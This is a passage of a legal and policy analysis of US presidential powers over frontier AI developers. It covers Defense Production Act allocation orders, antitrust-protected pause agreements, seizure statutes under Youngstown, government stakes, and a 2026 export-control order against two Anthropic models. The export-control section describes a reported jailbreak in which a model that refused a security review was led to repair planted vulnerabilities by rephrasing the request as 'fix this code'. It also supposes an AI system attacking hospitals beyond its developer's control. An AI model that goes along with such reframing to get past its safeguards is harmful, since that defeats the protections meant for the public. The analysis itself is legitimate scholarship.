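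It is less certain that the president could attach safety conditions. He can allocate "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and that phrase doesn't limit him to conditions about supply. The Berkeley law professor Dan Farber offers some support for a broad reading in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026), where he writes that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control" by the government.

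Commerce's *Allocation Actions* rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provide for three types of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for future rated orders. An allotment limits how much of something may go to a specific use, so Commerce could cap the number of chips companies use to train new models. A directive makes a company take or refrain from certain actions. The examples in the rules include an order to "stop or reduce production of an item" and a ban on using selected facilities. Commerce could therefore direct a developer to stop using a data center for a training run until a particular date. If the developer planned to go ahead anyway, the government could ask a court for an injunction before the violation happened, without posting a bond.

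But the rules allow allocation orders only to deal with supply problems. Commerce can use them when supply is too short for rated orders to meet defense requirements, or when relying on rated orders would cause a severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must distribute the orders equitably among suppliers and may not make anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order against a single developer because of what it was building would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

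Commerce must also write a plan first, setting out the quantities, the dates and the likely effect on civilian customers. The rules set no waiting period, so officials with a prepared draft could finish the plan quickly. Changing the rules would normally take much longer, because the Act requires Commerce to follow the ordinary rulemaking process.

### Whether stopping a training run promotes national defense

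A president might take chips away from a training run because the government needed them, for example to search hospital software for flaws. The government used allocation in a similar way during the Korean War.

The president might instead want to stop the run because the model would be dangerous, in which case the chips could sit idle. The definition of national defense can be read to cover this too. It includes critical infrastructure protection and efforts to reduce the country's vulnerability to terrorism. It also refers to emergency preparedness, which Mehra explains applies to accidents as well as deliberate attacks. LawAI cites guidance from the government's DPA committee that agencies can use the priorities and allocations powers to protect against cyberattacks. A president could plausibly argue that he is protecting the power grid by preventing a company from training a model that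 can disable it.

The best argument against using the Defense Production Act to slow or stop a developer is that Congress meant the president to promote national defense by keeping it supplied. As Mehra points out, the Act's declaration of policy is about adequate productive capacity and supply. A court that applied the major questions doctrine would probably require clearer wording before it let the president decide which AI models a company may build.

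The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, made a similar argument about Biden's order in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The group called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" and said Congress in the 1950s almost certainly did not intend to give the president licensing power over new technologies like AI. Calling it a licensing regime was an exaggeration, because Biden's reporting rule did not require developers to get permission for anything. But the term would be accurate for a system that gave chips only to companies the government had approved.

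Later events have undermined NTU's claim that AI has little provable connection to national defense. NTU cited as evidence a $5 million prize for a model that could perform like a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. AI models reached that level in 2025, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA to get Claude on its own terms.

### The limit on controlling the civilian market

A nationwide system of chip licenses would also have to satisfy 50 U.S.C. 4511(b), which bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes the two findings that Trump made for medical supplies in 2020. Reserving the country's AI chips for licensed companies would count as controlling general distribution, but an order to one developer probably would not.

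The president could easily find that AI chips are scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He would have more trouble finding that the government could not otherwise meet its defense needs for chips without seriously disrupting the civilian market. If his purpose were to keep chips away from dangerous projects, there would be no defense need for chips to meet. The provision's history also suggests that this use would be hard to justify. According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress generally ended the power to control allocation in the civilian market in 1953, except where shortages combined with defense demands.

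A court might not examine the finding closely. Trump's finding in March 2020 was a single sentence declaring that medical resources met the criteria.

The Act's definitions weaken the argument that computing time is a service and therefore outside this limit. Under them, services "ancillary to the use of" a product count as materials, and a court could treat renting time on AI chips as such a service.

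Congress may also tighten the limit. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment would end any control of the civilian market after one year, though the president could extend it by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defense required it. A longer pause in AI development would need a different legal basis.

### Slowing a developer by renting its chips

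A president could avoid most of these arguments by using rated orders to fill the data center with government work. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips rented from a cloud company. At the earlier price of $3 per chip-hour, the government would pay $216 million to take all of them for 30 days. The government would need real defense work for every chip, because the rules forbid it from ordering more than it needs.

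The developer would lose a month, or less if it found other chips. It could then resume training from its last saved copy of the model. The government could not lawfully renew the order just to keep the developer idle.

Allocation would also be much less effective against a model that already exists. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, and customers or thieves may have copies on machines that the government cannot identify. Commerce could order the developer's known data centers to stop running the model, but it would have to send the same order to everyone else who held the weights.

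### A pause by agreement

Developers might prefer to slow down together. In September 2026, Musk and Altman publicly agreed with Amodei's call for slower development. But competitors who agree to hold back their products risk an antitrust suit. Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defense against such suits if they act under a voluntary agreement approved by the government. LawAI suggests developers could use such an agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, and pause or pace the growth of their training runs.

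The companies cannot get this protection on their own, because the president has to initiate the agreement. The U.S. Code (50 U.S.C. 4558) sets out the procedure:

1. The president finds that there may be a direct threat to national defense or to the programs that prepare for it.
2. The official he puts in charge consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before consulting the companies, and gets the Attorney General's approval to go ahead.
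3. The companies work out the agreement at meetings that the official chairs and both antitrust agencies attend. The government normally announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a full transcript.
4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve its purpose.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the agency sponsoring the agreement to send the Attorney General and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency a written proposal explaining the agreement's purpose and the facts behind the president's finding.

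Suppose three developers used this procedure to agree not to start any training run above a certain size for 90 days, and a cloud company that lost their business sued them. To use the defense, the developers would have to prove that the pause was within the approved agreement, that they had followed the rules, and that the government had actively supervised it. The defense would not cover any agreement they also made on prices, or any action that the cloud company could show they took in order to violate the antitrust laws.

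The official heading of section 708 refers to expanding production capacity and supply, and the government has recently used the section for that purpose. An April notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes a consortium meant to secure the domestic supply of nuclear fuel. But the operative text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense," and a pause in response to a serious threat could meet that requirement. The Attorney General's finding would be harder to make because an agreement to produce less is among the most anticompetitive kinds. The Attorney General would have to explain why something milder, such as shared security standards, would not be enough.

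The president can shorten the procedure after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure." If the president personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs, the official can skip the ten-day consultation and the government can publish its notices later. An AI attack that shut down a power grid would qualify, but a company's discovery of a dangerous capability in testing probably would not. The Attorney General would still have to approve the agreement under the shortened procedure.

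An agreement can last five years, and the government can renew it, even if Congress lets the rest of the DPA lapse on December 11. But the Attorney General or the official in charge can end an agreement at any time, and the companies lose their protection for anything they do after that. An agreement would bind only the companies that joined it, so a rival in the United States or China could keep training.

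## Whether a president could take over an AI company

If a developer would not cooperate, a president might consider taking the company over. This is usually called nationalization, but people use that word for very different things. *The DPA* (Havens, 2023) says presidents can "effectively nationalize an industry" in an emergency, and treats the Defense Production Act as a major source of such powers. An economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel part of a move into "outright nationalization" in the institute's *Possible US government stakes in chip manufacturers threatens executive overreach*. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman says he wants the government to confiscate AI companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare."

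The word covers at least four kinds of control, and the law treats each differently:

| What the government gets | Legal basis today |
|---|---|
| Priority: the company serves the government before other customers | DPA Title I |
| Temporary control: officials run a data center and later return it | Three seizure laws for military production or wartime, and Section 706 for communications facilities |
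| Property: the government keeps a data center or the model weights | No general requisition law since 1953 |
| Ownership: the government holds shares and the votes that go with them | The company's consent; no general law for taking an American company's shares by force |

### The steel seizure of 1952

The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In late 1951, the steel companies and their workers could not agree on new contracts, and the union gave notice that it would strike when the old ones expired on December 31. President Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, a federal agency, and the union postponed the strike. The union accepted the board's proposals in March 1952, but the companies rejected them. The union then called a strike for April 9.

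American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a halt in steel production would endanger them. A few hours before the strike deadline, he signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies could still pay dividends, and under the order the government would return the mills once it no longer needed them. Truman therefore took temporary control of the mills, not ownership. He reported to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress took no action.

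The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three on June 2, 55 days after he signed the order. That was very fast for such an important case, but a government that seized an AI laboratory could copy its model weights in much less time.

Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim to be acting under a statute. Two laws allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions, and it called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." Black also found no such power in the Constitution, reasoning that being commander in chief did not entitle the president to take private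 property to keep labor disputes from stopping production.

The government argued that the companies should wait and sue for compensation. The Court disagreed, because it was unclear whether they could recover anything for an unlawful seizure and because the damage would be hard to measure. An AI company could cite the same reasons when asking for an immediate injunction.

### Jackson's three categories

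Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions by their relationship to what Congress has done:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is at its maximum, and anyone who challenges a seizure has a heavy burden of persuasion.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on abstract legal theory.
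3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb," and he can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize or condemn industrial property, and Truman had chosen a different method.

If a president ordered the Commerce Department to seize a frontier developer's data centers for their computing power after an AI attack on hospitals, the order would probably fall into the third category too. Congress has authorized him to use rated orders for that purpose, and it has passed seizure laws whose conditions he would be ignoring.

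The president would have a better case if an AI system was still attacking hospitals and its developer had lost control of it and could not or would not shut it down. The government could argue that Congress has never addressed that situation, which would put the order in the second category. The company would reply that Congress has passed seizure laws for production and wartime needs, and has let the broader requisition power in the DPA expire. I think the government's argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed.

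Other opinions in *Youngstown* would help the president, because five of the nine justices left room for a president to act alone in a worse crisis. Justice Harold Burton wrote that the case was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack," and left open what a president could do in that situation. Justice Tom Clark thought the Constitution gave the president extensive authority in a grave emergency, unless Congress had laid down a procedure for that type of crisis. The three dissenters would have upheld the steel seizure itself.

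### The seizure laws still in force

The DPA's original Title II would have been the most useful statute for a takeover. It let the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Congress let it expire in 1953, and the U.S. Code records its formal repeal in September 2009. A president cannot revive it by declaring an emergency.

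Of the three narrower laws that remain, only 50 U.S.C. 3816, from 1948, does not require a war or the threat of one. *Utilization of industry*, as the section is titled, lets the president place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy programs. If the company refuses or fails to fill the order, he can take immediate possession of its plant or other facility and operate it to produce what he ordered. A company could therefore lose its plant even if it tried to fill the order.

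This law fits AI badly because computing time may not count as an article or a material, and Anthropic sells Claude to the public as well as to the government. The president must also notify the Armed Services committees of any order above $25 million, which would rent 40,000 chips for less than nine days at $3 per chip-hour. The president must then wait through 60 days of a congressional session, during which either house can pass a resolution of disapproval. The Supreme Court ruled one-house vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, but the notice and waiting requirements might still apply. The law would work best against a developer that refused to deliver a custom military system Congress had paid for.

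The second law, 10 U.S.C. 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*), applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and has no dollar limit. It lets the president order products from a company and seize its plant if the company refuses. The plant must be able to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces," or be readily convertible to making them. Government lawyers could describe a military AI model as a necessary supply, but they would also have to persuade a court that a data center is a manufacturing plant.

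The broadest takeover power is in a 1917 law, 50 U.S.C. 82. In time of war, it lets the president requisition "any factory," even if the government has no contract with the owner and has not first placed an order. The law defines a factory to include a building used for manufacture or "any process," which could describe a data center. A company would argue that "process" means an industrial process, because Congress was writing about ships and war material.

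The 1917 law does not define "time of war." If Congress declared war after a foreign state's AI attack, the president could clearly use the law. If Congress did not, he could cite Jackson's remark in *Youngstown* that a state of war may exist without a declaration. But an accident at an American laboratory would not satisfy either wartime law.

Presidents have used these statutes as a substitute for the DPA. When the DPA lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush mimicked some of its provisions by executive order, as Mehra notes. Executive Order 12742, signed in January 1991, cites all three laws or their predecessors. It lets cabinet secretaries place compulsory orders but leaves the power to seize plants with the president. If Congress let the DPA lapse again, a president could still place compulsory military orders this way, but could not use it for the full range of civilian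 emergencies that the DPA covers.

All three laws are designed to get things produced, so they are much better suited to making a company produce something than to restraining it. None of them mentions information. If officials seized a data center that held a copy of the model weights, the company could argue that the law let them use the building but not take the trade secrets stored there. The government could reply that it cannot operate the data center without those files. I don't know of a case that settles this.

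### Buying shares instead of seizing them

The Trump administration has acquired stakes in private companies by agreement, which *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) contrasts with Truman's seizure. In August 2025, the government took 9.9 percent of Intel, using money Congress had provided to encourage chip manufacturing. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives it a say in certain decisions, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm. *The Shareholder President*, an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, calls the Intel stake unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorizing legislation and no date for selling the shares.

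Harrell thinks the government has plausible legal arguments for these deals, partly because the statutes it relied on do not forbid them. The government's greatest advantage is that a company that has agreed to a stake is unlikely to sue. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 may be an obstacle to taking a controlling stake, because it requires an agency to have specific legal authority to acquire a corporation that will act as an agency.

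Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Anthropic was not taking part.

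A 10 percent stake would give the president little control in a crisis, since other shareholders could outvote him. A golden share with a veto over the release of new models would be much more useful. But the government would have to negotiate it before the crisis, and U.S. Steel agreed to one only because it needed government approval to be sold.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even temporarily. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas concluded that because only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize a seizure or ratify one afterward. Compensation for an AI company could be enormous. Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026, more than a hundred times what Congress has provided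 for all DPA activities since fiscal year 2020.

The government could price a temporary seizure of a data center fairly easily, because companies rent out computing power every day. The 1917 law lets the president set the initial compensation. An owner who rejects that amount receives half of it and can sue for the rest. If the president valued a seized data center at $10 billion, an owner who rejected that figure would initially be owed $5 billion.

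Model weights are much harder to value. Anthropic's share price reflects its staff, customers, reputation and future models as well as its current weights. A court could consider what it would cost to train the model again, what the model would earn before a better one replaced it, or what a competitor would pay for the weights. These methods could produce very different valuations. The value might also collapse if the model had just caused a disaster.

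Courts generally base compensation on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. If officials copied the weights and left the company its own copy, the company could keep selling the model and might mainly lose the secrecy of the weights. Courts have valued intangible property before. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States*, which arose from the First World War, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how to compensate a company that said the government had requisitioned its contract for a ship.

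Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government could control Anthropic by seizing just two special shares. Under the structure Anthropic described to investors, a trust holds one that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds the other, which has 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has any claim to the company's economic value, so the government might pay far less than $1.4 trillion for them.

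Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and thinks a court might be skeptical of such a novel approach. He also thinks the price would not be zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something. The president would still need legal authority to take the shares, and the three seizure laws cover plants and factories, not stock. The idea would therefore be more useful to Congress than to a president acting alone.

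### Staff can leave

The government can seize a company's buildings, but none of the three laws lets the president force its engineers to stay. The 1948 law expressly preserves employees' protections under state and federal employment law. Truman's order depended on the steel companies' managers continuing to do their jobs.

Porcaro warns that engineers could leave after a takeover. How much that matters depends on the president's goal. A small team could probably shut down a data center or keep an existing model running for a while. Training a better model, or finding out why the current one behaved dangerously, would require researchers whom rival companies would be eager to hire. So a takeover would be least effective for developing AI for the government, the goal closest to what the seizure laws were written for.

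### The case for a takeover in an emergency

Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) makes the broadest argument, that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and oligarchs should not control it. Confiscating the companies for almost nothing, as he proposes, would violate the Fifth Amendment, but a government that paid a fair price for them could accept the rest of his argument.

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, proposes a more limited step. The president would use his war powers to put government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The directors would have no vote, but they could read every internal document about AI development and would have some say over whether projects were compatible with national security. The order would expire after a year unless renewed.

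The article argues that *Youngstown* does not apply because steel was not a potential threat to the existence of the state. It also argues that the government would not be taking property, since the directors would be collecting intelligence. The second argument is fairly good, at least for directors who only read documents. The first is weaker because Black based his opinion on who had the power to authorize the seizure, not on how dangerous the product was, and Jackson warned against using military powers to control domestic industry.

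The New Republic article adds that in a true emergency the president could ignore a ruling against him, as Lincoln did in 1861 when he defied Chief Justice Taney over habeas corpus. Doing so would set a dangerous precedent and give up the main advantage of acting under a statute, which is that banks, cloud providers and the company's own staff have a legal reason to obey.

Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership. That pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of permanent nationalization, but it has little bearing on whether the government should seize a data center for a week while a system inside it is attacking hospitals.

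The best argument for that week-long seizure is the one Clark took from Lincoln, who asked whether it was possible to "lose the nation and yet preserve the Constitution." The argument is much less persuasive for permanent ownership, because Congress has time to vote once the immediate danger has passed. After the Second World War, Congress passed a law that put atomic energy under government control.

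## Export controls and the 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner could use its two most capable models. Formally, the order required nothing more, but it forced Anthropic to withdraw both models within hours, without the government seizing anything or paying compensation. No earlier US government action had restrained an American AI developer so severely.

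### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). ECRA's powers are standing powers, so officials can use them before they know what caused an AI incident.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items, and whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some rules restrict exports to dangerous users even when the item is not on the list. For example, a company that can sell an ordinary laptop to a school in France without a license would need one to sell it to Chinese military intelligence.

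In export law, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A company can export technology without sending it abroad, because the EAR treat revealing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to the country that person comes from. A company in San Francisco that shows controlled source code to a French engineer on a work visa has exported the code to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

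BIS normally adds a control by publishing a rule, but it can impose one on a single company immediately by sending an is-informed letter. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to cover dealings with specific customers. The government does not publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow.

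ECRA exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes an agency announce a rule, invite comments and defend its reasoning in court. A company therefore cannot bring the usual claim that a decision was "arbitrary and capricious." It can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress authorized, but the second argument is much harder to win without the Administrative Procedure Act.

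A willful violation of ECRA can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year for disobeying a rated order under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

### The release and the order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

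At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main sentence, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the AI blogger thezvi, required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A customer later alleged in court that BIS had given the company about 90 minutes to comply.

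Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why they feared this. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

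Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even a fairly good check would have left it at risk. If a company had 7 million American users and 3 million foreign ones, a quickly built system that classified 99 percent of each group correctly would still let in 30,000 foreigners, any of whom could put the company in violation of the order. It would also lock out 70,000 Americans.

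The Commerce Department appears to have wanted a complete shutdown. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Dario Amodei told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, the government knowingly used export controls, which are meant to restrict foreigners' access, to cut off Americans' access as well.

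The shutdown also hurt the government and its allies. The National Security Agency had been using the latest Mythos model and was among those affected, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards, reportedly asked for an exemption but did not get one.

### The disputed jailbreak

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

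thezvi quotes an account of the experiment by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report. The researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with deliberately planted ones, and asked several models to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code," it did. They then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control.

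The government described the discovery as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." In Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort. An official blamed the company's "recklessness," as quoted in the headline of Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

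Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. It reported that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company also said that on June 12 the government had given it only verbal evidence.

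Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the problem look small, but Moussouris's account supports the company's position. The best counterargument is that a jailbreak may be dangerous even if the first person to try it gets nothing harmful. thezvi suggests testing this on real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, to see whether the jailbreak lets someone exploit the flaw with Fable. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon found, but officials may have had other information.

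Accounts of the government's reasons also conflict. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, fears about cybersecurity, and concern that unauthorized Chinese users had gained access. The last claim came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House official told *Wired* that Jassy had called the Treasury Secretary about Fable's vulnerabilities, but the *Financial Times* reported that he had discussed broader concerns about advanced models.

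BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. Anthropic had reported in its June 30 post that researchers from the center had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

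Part of the disagreement was about the standard for controlling a model. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, based on whether the model lets an adversary do something other available tools do not, from a capability-based approach, based only on whether the model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's comparison with other models was a good defense under the incremental-risk approach but irrelevant under the capability-based one. The capability-based approach is easier to apply in an emergency, but it could justify restricting nearly every advanced model.

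### How the controls ended

Commerce partly relented on June 26, when Lutnick let about 100 approved organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, described by Fortune (2026), he credited Anthropic's work with the government for "significant progress." Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the license requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

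He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* carried a Reuters report on what the company had promised in return:

- to detect and address security risks in the models proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
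- to tell the government about any malicious activity

Lutnick wrote that Commerce could impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it would also mistakenly block harmless coding requests more often. The company offered the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It said it would assign technical staff to help with the tests and provide computing power for government research.

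Commerce had therefore used a temporary restriction on two models to obtain promises about future models. ECRA gives Commerce no general power to require developers to submit their models for testing, and the president's June 2 executive order on AI had only asked them to do so voluntarily.

### OpenAI's staged release

On June 26, OpenAI said it would initially release three of its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners. It had shown the government what the models could do, and the government had asked it to start with a small group. OpenAI told officials who the partners were, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) reported that the company had agreed to let the administration screen users.

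OpenAI did this at the government's request, without a public order. It called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want government reviews of access to become the default. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because its main competitor had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier.

Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process. A developer that believed him might slow a release without receiving a letter, and courts would then have no order to review.

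### Whether a model is a controlled item

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Both apply only if export law covers the model and Anthropic exports it by letting a foreigner use it.

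Export law covers model weights most easily, because they are files that someone can copy and send abroad. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some advanced models, but Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Lutnick's order applied to "the Mythos or Fable models" themselves. Mayer Brown thinks this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

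A model counts as technology only if it is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick did not identify that item. Commerce could say that Fable 5 contains information needed to build hacking tools, but most of the model has nothing to do with hacking. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

Commerce could instead classify the model as software. That would support controlling a copy that Anthropic sent abroad, but it would weaken the ban on access by foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software.

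Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the order, argued that no existing export classification covers AI models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Section 744.22 weakens this objection because it applies to any item subject to the EAR, including items BIS has never put on its list. Commerce would probably win an argument about weights but would have more difficulty with one about the model as a whole.

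### Whether remote use is an export

This was the weakest part of Commerce's case. A person who uses Claude sends text to a server and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. Under the EAR, a company releases technology when it lets a foreigner inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, and reading Claude's answers does not reveal its weights.

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which BIS still had on its website in June 2026.

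Congress seems to have shared that understanding. The Remote Access Security Act would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending when Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. A court could ask why Congress would need the bill if BIS already had the power. Commerce could reply that a bill passed by one chamber is poor evidence of what a 2018 statute means. If the bill became law, Commerce would no longer have to defend its theory of remote use but would still have to show that a model is an item under the EAR.

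Commerce's best argument would be that Anthropic exports technology whenever its model gives a foreigner certain kinds of answers. For example, a foreign user might ask the model to break into a particular kind of server and receive working code. Rozenshtein thinks the export rules arguably cover such an output, because it could be information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks.

This would not make every answer an export. A German student who asks for essay help, for example, receives nothing that export law controls. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The ban's legality would then depend on the same facts that are disputed about the jailbreak.

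Anthropic could have relied on the advisory opinions and kept Fable 5 running on American servers. thezvi thinks a literal reading of the law may have allowed this, but that trying it would have been insane. If a court had disagreed, Anthropic's executives could have faced prison.

### Whether a risk from China and Russia supports a worldwide ban

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a license for users in every country, including Canada and Britain.

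Commerce could argue that a narrower order, limited to users in China, would be easy to evade because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Canada or disguise his location. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use them, but calls a worldwide requirement for every foreign person unprecedented.

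The text also lets BIS require a license for "specific exports," which is hard to reconcile with an order covering every foreign national worldwide. Commerce further weakened its position on June 26 with a partial exemption that let foreign employees of approved organizations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Officials evidently thought they could judge some foreign users by where they worked, which makes it harder to argue that only a universal ban could address the risk.

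### Whether Commerce could act by letter

Section 4817 helps support the order's procedure and geographic scope. It expressly lists informing a person of a license requirement as an example of an interim control, and it does not limit the controls to China, Russia or any other list of countries.

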